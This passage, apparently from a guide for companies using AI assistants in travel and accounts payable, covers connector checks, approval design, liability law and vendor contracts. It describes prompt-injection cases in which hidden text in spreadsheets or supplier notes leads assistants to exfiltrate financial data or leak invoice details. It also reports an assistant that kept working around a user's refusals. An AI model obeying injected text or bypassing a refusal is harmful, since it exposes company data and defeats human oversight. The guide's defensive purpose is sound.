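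Software vendors also restrict what outside programs may do with data. In May 2025 Slack, a workplace messaging service, changed its terms to prohibit exporting messages in bulk through its programming interface or using them to train language models. A company that wants its assistant to search years of messages about suppliers would have to check whether its method is still allowed. It would also have to check the terms for fares and hotel rates, which a distributor may let a customer display but not store or combine with a competitor's.

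Travel suppliers also often track the number of searches per booking, and may charge for excess searches or slow them down. An employee might compare five flights before buying one, but an assistant checking prices every few minutes could make hundreds of searches. The company should get written permission for how its assistant will use the service, including how often it will search and how long it will keep the results.

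### Bookings through unapproved assistants

An employee can also book a trip through an assistant on her own phone, perhaps because the ticket is cheaper, and plan to claim the cost afterwards. But the booking never enters the travel and expense platform, so the company has no record of where she is. If an earthquake or a strike closes the airport in Madrid while she is there, the travel manager's list of affected travellers won't include her.

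Card statements give a company little information about an employee's trip. An airline charge may show the date of purchase but not the destination, and a hotel often charges the card only at check-out. If the employee paid with a personal card, the company may first learn of the trip from an expense claim filed after the employee is home.

The company also loses its negotiated rates and the agency's help with changes, and she may have typed her passport number into a service the company has no contract with. Blocking such services on company computers won't stop her from using her phone. The company can do more by making the approved route easy, requiring employees to forward any outside confirmation to the platform before they travel, and refusing to reimburse trips that skip this step, except in emergencies. An administrator can also require approval before any outside application receives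 a token for a company account. This rule targets the kind of connection that exposed Vercel.

### Checks before and after connecting

The company should name one person as the owner of each connection. The table lists what that person should check.

| Subject | Before connecting | While connected |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Follow the link in the vendor's own documentation | Confirm that the operator and host are still the same |
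| Version | Pin the connector and the packages it relies on | Test each update with invented data before using it |
| Tokens | Ask who stores them, how, and for how long | Cancel unused ones, and those of departed staff |
| Data location | List the companies and countries that will hold the data | Ask about new subcontractors |
| Notice of changes | Require notice of new tools, descriptions and hosts | Compare fingerprints and block anything that differs |
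| Disconnection | Find out how to revoke access without the vendor's help | Rehearse it twice a year |
| Manual fallback | Write down how staff will book and pay without the assistant | Try it for a day |

Checking the origin would have exposed postmark-mcp, because Postmark had never published a connector on npm. Popularity is a poor substitute for this check. Kraishan found almost no relationship between the number of weaknesses in a connector's code and its stars on GitHub, which programmers use to mark projects they like. The most popular tenth of connectors did better than the rest, but his scanner still reported serious weaknesses in about 7.5% of them, including some false alarms.

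Tests should resemble real use. Deadbugz behaved normally for its first three calls, so a tester should make dozens of calls on different days and compare the tool descriptions before and after. For a booking connector, the tester should also use the vendor's test system to cut the connection during a purchase, repeat the request and count the tickets issued.

A company can run fewer of these checks on a hosted connector, because the vendor controls the version and can change it overnight. The company therefore has to rely more on its contract, which should require the vendor to report a breach promptly (Asana's customers waited 12 days for notice) and to provide a log of every call made with the company's tokens. A small company may have little power to negotiate these terms, but it can still limit the number of connections and keep any vendor that refuses the terms away from payments and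 supplier records.

Removing a connector from the assistant's menu may leave its token valid. To disconnect it fully, the owner has to revoke the token in the accounting or travel system itself, then confirm that a test call fails. If the connector's operator has had a breach, the company should also change any passwords or keys that were in the data the operator could read, because the thief in the Drift case searched for them.

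The fallback for travel can be as simple as the agency's telephone number and a daily copy of all current and upcoming trips, with the copy stored outside the connected systems. For payments, at least two people should still know how to enter and release an invoice directly in the accounting system. Staff who haven't done this for a year may find their permissions have expired, and a rehearsal can reveal this before supplier payments are due.

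## When does human approval protect the company?

Most of the controls described so far leave some decisions to a person, such as the clerk who releases a payment or the traveller who confirms a fare. That person's approval can stop a bad action only under four conditions:

- The approver sees the action the software will carry out, with its actual values.
- She can check it against a source that neither the assistant nor the supplier's message controls.
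- She has enough time to check.
- She answers through a channel the assistant can't use, so it can't approve its own request or change what she sees.

Two demonstrations on spreadsheet assistants show how easily a product can fail to meet the first condition.

### A prompt that hid the formula

PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes a November 2025 test of Claude for Excel, Anthropic's spreadsheet assistant. The attack worked like the one on Ramp's assistant, with hidden instructions in imported industry figures, except that Claude for Excel asked for permission first.

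The user asked for a chart comparing the company with its industry. Claude responded with a permission request headed "Add visualization", which looked like what she had asked for but stated only that Claude wanted to set a range of cells. The request didn't show the formula. Once the user approved, the formula loaded an image from the attacker's server and sent the company's revenue growth and margins there. Excel warns about outside connections, but not for workbooks the user created on her own computer.

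In some runs, Claude also destroyed the evidence by accident. It checked the cell before the image had loaded, treated the blank cell as an error and put an ordinary chart over it, so anyone who reviewed the finished sheet would have seen nothing odd.

PromptArmor reports that Anthropic then added a red warning that shows the full formula when the formula could contact an outside server. In a retest on 24 November, the warning didn't always appear, and it left out invisible characters that could carry data. PromptArmor suspects that a language model decides when to show the warning. If so, an attacker's text might influence that decision too. Anthropic's documentation for the beta version, *Claude in Excel*, lists the spreadsheet functions that require confirmation, and ordinary code could check formulas against such a list without a model.

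Anthropic now tells users to open only trusted spreadsheets with the product and to review confirmations carefully. An accounts payable team can't follow the first piece of advice, because it works largely with files from outside the company.

### A setting that did not stop a script

OpenAI's spreadsheet assistant, ChatGPT for Google Sheets, has a setting called "Apply edits automatically". A user who turns it off expects to approve changes first. PromptArmor's *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that succeeded with the setting off.

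The user again imported a table with hidden text and asked the assistant to add the data to a financial model. The assistant ran a script, a small program that the attacker controlled, with the permissions the user had granted to the extension. No approval request appeared, probably because the setting covers edits to cells, and copying data out doesn't edit anything. The script copied the financial model, found a link in it to a budgeting spreadsheet, copied that too, and continued until it had taken 12 workbooks. The "stop" button didn't stop a script that was already running.

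The script could also cover the assistant's sidebar with a copy that the attacker controls. An approval button in that sidebar would then not protect the company, so the approver needs a separate channel. For a payment, she could use the accounting system's approval page or the bank's app on her phone.

PromptArmor reported the problem on 8 May, got an automated reply, followed up twice and published on 27 May. A member of OpenAI's security team then said that the company had overlooked the report in its disclosure process and had removed the model's ability to write such scripts. This was a better fix than adding another approval request, because it doesn't depend on a user noticing anything.

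Some products request approval that is too broad. According to PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, users of GPT for Excel and Sheets approve edits once per session, and that approval covers later edits they haven't seen.

### When every detail on the screen looks right

An approver can see the exact action and still miss what is wrong with it. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an assistant to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the totals. An instruction injected into a supplier's note causes the assistant to copy the individual invoice lines into the report. The assistant then asks for approval to send the report to the auditor. The user has already allowed this tool and recipient, and the file name is ordinary.

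In a test of four approval screens, 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Twenty volunteers used each screen.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool and values | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
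| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. The benefit of rearranging it is less certain, because the estimated difference between the last two screens ranged from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests in a test where half the requests were unsafe. A clerk who sees one unsafe request a month would probably be less alert.

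### Approval fatigue

Frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people no longer paying close attention to what they approve. Suppose the example company's assistant asks for approval 200 times a day. At 30 seconds per decision, reviewing the requests would take 100 minutes a day. At the 38.6 seconds that Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed with a full log, it would take more than two hours. A busy clerk can save most of that time by clicking "approve" without reading.

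The best evidence that people approve requests they should refuse comes from programming. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming assistant approve 97% of permission requests. That figure alone proves little, since most requests are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replace one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than employees would, because they weren't working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing these requests with an automatic check.

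Smaller, independent sources also found problems with human approval. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests, and 3 said they read requests carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of AI assistants mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't tell them enough. Interviews with 12 users for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) suggested that people often don't notice when their oversight slips.

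### The case for more automation

People also approve fraudulent invoices, as the FBI's figures on business email compromise show. A company that adds a human approver to every step may therefore gain less protection than it expects.

In Anthropic's study, the automatic check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, and that rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Human testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands it missed. On these figures, a tired person reviewing whatever the check lets through would add very little protection.

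Hossain and colleagues also tested software that tracks where data came from and blocks actions that break the user's instructions. For one model, the software cut the number of runs with a harmful action from 52 to 6 out of 120, while the number of legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100.

Software is also better suited to catching very rare problems. PYMNTS's *What the Treasury and SEC Can Teach CFOs About Fraud* (2026) reports that the US Treasury screened more than 1.1 billion payments in fiscal 2026 and stopped about 13,500 payments to ineligible people, worth $175 million, or roughly one payment in 81,000. An employee who checked one payment every 30 seconds for eight hours a day would see an ineligible one about every 85 working days.

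But the Treasury was comparing payments with data on who was eligible, and that kind of check depends on the quality of the data. Anthropic's automatic check looks for commands that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at outside systems. It can't determine whether a new bank account belongs to the cleaning firm, because that information isn't in the conversation. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

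Results outside programming are also less favourable to automation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of everyday tasks. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who judged every action blocked slightly more of these seven than an automatic reviewer did, but the difference was about six percentage points and could easily be chance. They also had little time to grow tired, since they judged only 18 requests.

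Companies should let software make the comparisons it has reliable data for, such as an invoice against a purchase order, and save people's attention for the few decisions that need a phone call or knowledge of the business. They should also check whether employees or software currently review the assistant's requests. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic review would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, so employees may stop seeing requests that a finance manager assumes they are reading.

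### Tiers for the example company

The company can sort actions by how much harm they could do and whether it could undo them. This is how the example company might do so:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| View a trip or an invoice | Nothing changes, though data could leak | Nobody |
| Draft a payment or an expense report | Yes, by deleting the draft | Nobody, until someone releases or submits it |
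| Rebook a cancelled flight on the same route, below a set fare | Usually, for a fee | Nobody, but the traveller gets a notice |
| Book a trip within policy | Usually, for a fee | The traveller |
| Pay up to $5,000 on a matched invoice, to an account long on file | Only if the bank can recover the money | One accounts payable employee |
| Pay more than $5,000, or a bill with no order to match | Only if the bank can recover the money | That employee and a manager |
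| Make the first payment to a new or changed account | Only if the bank can recover the money | Two people, after an out-of-band check |
| Change a supplier's bank account | The entry, yes; payments already sent, perhaps not | Two people, after an out-of-band check, without the assistant |

The last row is in the top tier because money can leave the company before anyone restores the old account number, even though restoring it takes an employee only seconds.

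Tiers also give reviewers more time for requests that aren't routine. Suppose 150 of the 200 daily requests fall into the rows that need no approval, and 40 of the other 50 are routine. At 30 seconds each, the routine ones take 20 minutes. If the company still spends 100 minutes a day on approvals, that leaves 80 minutes for the remaining ten requests, or eight minutes each, which is long enough to call a supplier.

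The company should set the tiers itself instead of leaving them to each employee. One group in Yan's study wrote its own standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They let through 148 actions that went beyond the task, 133 of which they had personally approved. A firm "never" for changes to bank details would have spared them that decision.

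A refusal also has to prevent the assistant from working around it. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) refused several requests, but the assistant continued another way. When a manager rejects a payment, the accounting system should therefore block that invoice until a person reopens it, so that the assistant can't resubmit it in two parts.

Whoever sets the tiers can weaken them. In The Daily Upside's *Where CFOs Draw the Line on AI Authority*, Dean Quiambao, a partner at the accounting firm Armanino, recommends separating the employees who configure AI tools from those who approve the accounting results. Otherwise a dishonest administrator could raise the $5,000 limit and then approve the payment himself.

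### What a payment approval screen must show

The screen has to show the payee, the account and whether it is new, the amount, the purpose, and where each value came from. For the forged cleaning invoice, the manager should see something like this:

| Field | What the screen shows | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Payee | The cleaning firm | Supplier master file |
| Account to be paid | On file since 2023, no recent change | Master file and its change history |
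| Account on the invoice | Different from the one on file | Invoice, written by the sender |
| Amount | €8,400 requested, €4,800 ordered | Invoice and purchase order |
| Purpose | Office cleaning, September | Purchase order |
| Requested by | The clerk, through the assistant | Access token and session record |

If the screen showed only a summary, such as "Pay September cleaning invoice, €8,400", instead of the two mismatches, the manager would have no reason to refuse. She needs the date of the last account change because a criminal may already have altered the master file so that its account matches the one on the invoice.

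The accounting system should build the approval screen with ordinary code from its own records, as AP2's trusted surface does for purchases. Any explanation from the assistant should appear below these fields, labelled as the assistant's. The system must also tie the approval to the exact values on the screen. If the account or the amount changes afterwards, even by a cent, the approval should lapse and the manager should see a new request.

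### The record to keep

An investigator needs to be able to reconstruct each action later. IT-Online's *Get governance right before scaling AI* (2026) quotes similar advice from Alex Levine of the research firm Gartner, who says finance teams should be able to reconstruct what the assistant planned, accessed and produced in every run. The entry for the cleaning invoice could look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry |
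|---|---|
| User | The clerk, signed in with her own account |
| Assistant | Product, model version and session number |
| Tool | "Draft payment", with the supplier number, invoice number and amount |
| Data read | The email and its attachment, the supplier's entry, the purchase order |
| Policy applied | Three-way match, which failed on the amount |
| Approver | The manager, the screen she saw, and the times she opened and answered it |
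| Result | Rejected, no payment sent |

Approval times show whether a manager had time to review the payments. If she approves 40 in a minute, she didn't read them. The company can also plant an occasional false invoice in a test batch and count how many approvers catch it.

The connector and the accounting system should write the record, because an assistant's own log may be wrong or incomplete. Claude in Excel, for example, could log its actions in an extra tab of the workbook it was editing. The log helps a user retrace her steps, but the assistant can also change the file that contains it.

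Vendors' records are only partly helpful. Anthropic's audit logs for large customers don't include activity in Claude for Excel, though those customers can get it through a separate service, the Compliance API. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* states that prompts and responses are available through a similar service. The company still has to match these conversations to entries in its accounting system, which is much easier if both contain the same session number.

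The company also has to keep its own copy of these conversations. Anthropic deletes Claude for Excel inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions, so a company that discovers a changed bank account after two monthly payments could find that the conversation that led to the change no longer exists. The stored copies will contain confidential data and perhaps the attacker's text, so few people should have access to them, and nobody should give them to an assistant that has payment tools.

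### What to do after a bad action

If money has left the company's account, one employee should immediately call the bank and ask it to recall the payment while another cuts off the assistant's access. Neither should wait to find out whether the cause was an injected instruction, a dishonest employee or an error.

1. Revoke the assistant's access and refresh tokens in the accounting and travel systems. Closing the chat or pressing "stop" is not enough, as the script in Google Sheets showed.
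2. Freeze the assistant's cards, and any virtual cards it has requested.
3. Hold every pending payment to the same account, and to any supplier whose details changed recently.
4. Save the logs, the session and the original documents before anyone deletes the suspicious email or resets the assistant.
5. Call the real supplier on a number from before the incident, and correct the master file from its change history.

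The team then has to find out what else the assistant read. If the false account number came from an email, they should look for other sessions that opened the same email and for other messages from that sender. They should also check everything the assistant wrote afterwards, including supplier notes and drafts, because a copied instruction could affect a later session. If the assistant had access to confidential files, the team should assume the attacker may have them and look for outgoing requests. In PromptArmor's demonstration, links from one spreadsheet led to 11 more.

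Before restoring access, the company should run the same document through its test copy of the invoice process. If the assistant still attempts the bad action, the company should at least remove the tool that made it possible. It can then reconnect the reading tools and leave payments to staff until the assistant no longer attempts the action in a repeated test.

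## Who bears the loss, and which rules apply?

If the bank can't recover a stolen payment, the company whose assistant sent it will usually bear the loss. To get a refund from the bank, the company generally has to argue that it never authorised the payment. That argument is hard to make when its assistant used valid credentials and a tool the company had given it. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on a payment by an assistant that followed injected instructions.

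The legal uncertainty mainly concerns payments that an assistant releases itself. It doesn't arise if a criminal gets the cleaning firm's account number replaced in the master file and the treasurer then releases the monthly payment. The bank will treat that payment as authorised because she approved that amount to that account, even though someone deceived her.

### Business transfers in the United States

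In the US, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, while Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form, covers business payment orders and wire transfers. Consumers aren't necessarily better protected than companies when an AI assistant makes the payment. According to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm alert, the law presumes that a consumer who gives an assistant her credentials has authorised its payments, even ones she didn't intend.

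New York's version of the business rule, the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), makes a company responsible for an order if the company authorised it or is bound by it under agency law, which decides when one party's acts commit another. A 1996 comment from the Kansas Office of Revisor of Statutes treats an order as authorised if the sender's agent sent it. Goodwin applies similar reasoning to AI and considers disputes with banks "largely settled". In its view, a customer who hands over credentials is responsible for what follows, unless the bank broke its own security procedure or knew the customer had withdrawn the credentials.

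A company can also be responsible for a payment order it didn't authorise. Banks and business customers usually agree on a security procedure, which the New York State Senate's *Security Procedure* (2025) defines as a way to verify that an order is the customer's or to detect errors. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank proves it followed the procedure in good faith, the order takes effect "whether or not authorized". For example, the bank may require a code from a registered device. If the assistant supplies that code, the bank has followed this step of the procedure, whatever the invoice contained.

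There is an exception, but it probably wouldn't help the company. The company would have to prove that the order didn't come from anyone it had entrusted with payments or from anyone who, in the words of Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 4-A-203*, "obtained access to transmitting facilities of the customer", even if the company wasn't at fault. A criminal who steers the company's assistant has arguably obtained that access, though a court could read the words more narrowly, since the criminal only sent an invoice.

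The company's choice of security procedure can therefore affect who bears the loss. Courts judge whether a procedure is reasonable partly by the size and frequency of the customer's payments and by the alternatives the bank offered. If a company refuses a reasonable procedure and agrees in a record to be bound by a weaker one, the weaker one legally counts as reasonable. In *Choice Escrow v. BancorpSouth* (2014), a federal appeals court left a company with a $440,000 loss after it declined its bank's offer to require two people for each transfer. A company that turns down the same offer so its AI assistant can pay invoices overnight would risk the same result.

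The company can improve its position by giving the bank written restrictions, such as a daily limit or a list of permitted accounts. A bank that accepts an order that breaches them can't rely on the security procedure. But the bank doesn't have to follow a restriction that conflicts with its agreement with the company or arrives too late to act on.

### Business transfers in the UK and the EU

British and European law depends more on consent. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, and banks must refund unauthorised payments promptly. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, applies these rules to a very small business that lets an assistant pay invoices under £1,000. In this example, hidden text in an invoice leads the assistant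 to pay a fraudster's account.

The bank can argue that the owner consented in advance by giving the assistant authority to pay. The owner can reply that consent to pay an invoice doesn't cover a payment caused by instructions hidden in it. RUSI distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified accounts from wider discretion to choose who receives the money. A company that had put the narrower authority in writing could better argue that it hadn't consented to a payment to a new account.

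The UK also requires refunds for authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending money. This scheme protects consumers, charities and microenterprises, so the example company, with a few hundred employees, is too large to claim. The rules define the fraud as deceiving or manipulating "a consumer", and RUSI points out that it is unclear how they apply when the fraudster deceives software instead.

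Larger companies can also lose some of their protection by contract. The 2017 regulations allow a bank and a larger business to agree to drop the rules that require the bank to prove authorisation and that limit the payer's share of an unauthorised loss. The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) contains a similar option. Under both laws, a bank that sends the money to the account number in the order has generally carried out the payment correctly, even if the account belongs to a criminal.

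PSD2 uses the same basic test as the UK. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, according to the law firm Ashurst. The test may change in both the EU and the UK. HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asked whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability need updating for AI payments, and noted that the EU had provisionally agreed new payment laws. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026).

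In a speech reported in Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, noted that human agents who exceed their instructions normally become responsible for what they do. Software has no legal personality, so it can't take on that responsibility. If the law treats an assistant as the company's tool, the company may be liable for everything the assistant does, even when it exceeds its authority.

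### Corporate cards

US consumers can dispute a credit card charge for goods they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. This right comes from the Truth in Lending Act, which mostly excludes business credit. The Act's $50 limit on liability for unauthorised charges does cover business cards, but an issuer that provides ten or more cards for a company's employees can agree different terms with the company. The limit wouldn't apply if the assistant had authority to use the card. Goodwin thinks an AI agent that exceeds its instructions arguably still has that authority, because the legal standard includes apparent authority, which exists when the customer's conduct leads others to believe the agent is authorised.

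The company may have a better claim against the firm that provides the assistant. Goodwin considers this the main unsettled area because the answer depends on what the user asked for, what the assistant understood and what records exist. In Goodwin's example, an assistant books a connecting flight that meets all the traveller's stated conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller could argue that she authorised only a ticket she could use.

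Card networks have begun to set conditions for AI payments. According to Goodwin, Visa requires providers to register, authenticate the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. A provider that complies will probably avoid fines from the network, but its customers can still sue it for exceeding their instructions.

One issuer has promised to cover assistants' mistakes. American Express' *The next generation of commerce* describes Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which the company announced in April 2026 and says it will offer "in the future". Kiplinger has already told readers that American Express is the only card provider offering such protection. The published terms are provisional:

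| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| Cards | US credit cards from two named American Express companies |
| Assistant | Registered with American Express and connected through its developer kit |
| Evidence | American Express must receive the purchase request that the cardholder authenticated |
| Covered error | The purchase differs from that request |
| Amount | The full charge and other reasonable charges that result directly from the error |
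| First step | The cardholder must try to return the purchase where possible |
| Possible refusals | Fraudulent claims, and requests too subjective to check, such as "best" |

The terms don't mention business or corporate cards, so a company should get written confirmation before relying on them. They also give little protection against a manipulated choice, because a bad hotel within the employee's price limit still matches her request.

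### What a signed record can prove

A dispute over an AI assistant's purchase can remain unresolved even when every record is accurate. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that buys a shirt after the user told it to find one but not buy it. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the AI provider has the instruction not to buy, but nothing links the instruction to the charge. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports the same problem for banks, which may see what an assistant spent but not what the customer authorised.

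A mandate, the signed record used in the Agent Payments Protocol, can supply part of that link:

| Question in a dispute | Does a mandate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Did the employee approve this payee and amount? | Yes, if she signed that purchase with her own key |
| Did anyone change the terms after she signed? | Yes |
| Did the purchase stay within her limits? | Only for the limits she signed |
| Did hidden text influence the assistant? | No, an investigator needs a log of what it read |
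| Does the account belong to the supplier? | No |
| Who must repay the money? | No, this depends on the law and the contracts |

A mandate can also hurt the company's case. If an employee signed broad limits without reading them closely, the bank or merchant can use her signature as evidence that she authorised the purchase.

### Accounting, card-data and privacy duties

Existing rules on financial controls, card data and privacy still apply when a company uses an assistant. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their internal control over financial reporting every year. The official definition of that control includes reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management and directors have authorised. If an assistant can change suppliers or release payments, management must therefore consider it in the assessment, and outside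 auditors may test the controls around it.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission has already connected these duties to payment fraud. In 2018 it investigated nine listed companies that had lost nearly $100 million in total to emails from fake executives and suppliers. It brought no charges but warned companies to consider such threats when designing their accounting controls. The same reasoning should apply if a fraudulent email deceives an AI assistant. A private company may have no such duty, but its auditors and lenders may still ask who can release a payment.

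The card industry's security standard, PCI DSS, binds merchants and service providers through their contracts. It allows only people and systems that need card numbers to access them, and prohibits merchants from keeping the card's security code after a payment has been approved. If a travel agency's connector returns full card numbers to an assistant, the numbers can end up in the AI provider's conversation logs, and the systems that store those logs may then have to meet the standard too. A company that only pays with its own cards should ask its card issuer which parts of the standard apply.

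Traveller records are personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British equivalent. Some are especially sensitive, such as meal requests or wheelchair requests, which may reveal a traveller's religion or disability. The employer is usually the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the assistant's vendor is usually a "processor", which acts on the employer's instructions. The law requires a written contract between them. Freshfields (2026), a law firm, notes that the controller normally has primary liability, but a processor that exceeds its authority may become a controller itself. That could happen if a vendor used itineraries to train its own model without permission.

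The controller normally has 72 hours after learning of a breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The vendor must tell the controller without undue delay. A company that doesn't know which vendors hold its itineraries will struggle to meet the 72-hour deadline.

### What is binding and what is advice

Most official guidance written specifically for AI agents is voluntary:

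| Document or proposal | Main relevance | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Joint guidance from CISA and four allied countries, May 2026 | Limited access and gradual expansion | Advice |
| NSA paper on MCP, May 2026 | Logging and connector security | Advice |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre article, December 2025 | Prompt injection as a lasting risk | Advice |
| Concept paper from the US standards institute NIST, February 2026 | Identifying and authorising AI agents | Proposal for a project |
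| AI AGENT Act, US Senate bill S. 5051, July 2026 | Would require NIST to identify or develop standards for proving delegated authority | Bill, not law |
| Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) expectations, November 2026 | AI agents in financial services | Guidance on rules that bind financial firms |

Voluntary guidance can still matter in a dispute, because a court or insurer may use it to judge whether a company took reasonable care.

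The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) is for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms, so it places no direct duty on the example company's accounts department. It could still affect the company through its bank. Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA asked firms to consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent, and what liabilities they would take on. A cautious bank might refuse such payments or change its terms to make the customer responsible for them.

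Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for the AI they use, even if another company supplies it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* lists fines and prosecution among the possible penalties for breaking existing rules. The FCA also plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The regulator has said that its rules on reporting major incidents will cover significant AI failures and near misses.

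### Terms to negotiate with vendors

Contracts will decide many questions the law leaves open. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) warns that the AI provider, the payment firm, the bank and the merchant may each describe themselves as limited intermediaries, leaving the customer with nobody to claim from. A company should therefore compare its contracts across the whole payment chain.

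The liability cap deserves the most attention. Software vendors often limit their liability to the fees paid in the previous 12 months. If the example company pays $2,000 a month for its assistant, that cap is $24,000. In the earlier example of a changed bank account, the company lost $96,000 in two payments, so it would be $72,000 short even if the vendor accepted full responsibility. The contract may also exclude "indirect" losses, and the company should make sure that stolen payments don't count as indirect.

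| Term | What to ask for |
|---|---|
| Liability cap | A separate, higher cap for payments outside the agreed limits and for data breaches |
| Authority | A list of what the assistant may do, and a statement of who bears the loss if it does more |
| Incident notice | Notice within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, including for suspected incidents |
| Logs | Tool calls and the data behind them, in a form the company can export and keep |
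| Audit rights | Independent security reports every year, and an inspection after a serious incident |
| Changes | Notice of new models, tools and subcontractors, with time to test them |
| Data | Fixed deletion dates, and no training on the company's data without permission |
| Revocation | The vendor bears losses from any payment made after the company has withdrawn access |

Each vendor should be responsible for what it controls. The assistant's provider can log what the model read, the connector's operator can protect the access tokens, and the travel platform can prevent duplicate bookings and keep travellers' data separate. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* suggests that contracts may need to define when an AI agent acts on a customer's behalf and how the parties share the loss from its mistakes.

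The company also has to check its existing contracts. PYMNTS's *MCP Server Access to Corporate Systems Raises Legal Issues* (2026) reports a warning from the law firm ZwillGen that agreements with partners and suppliers may prohibit AI processing of their data. For example, if a hotel chain's negotiated rates are confidential, sending them to an AI provider could breach the contract even if nobody steals them.

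If a vendor refuses these terms, the company can ask its insurer in writing whether its crime policy covers a payment by a deceived assistant, because a policy may cover fraud against employees but not against software. If neither the vendor nor the insurer will cover such a payment, the company should set the assistant's payment limit at an amount the company can afford to lose.
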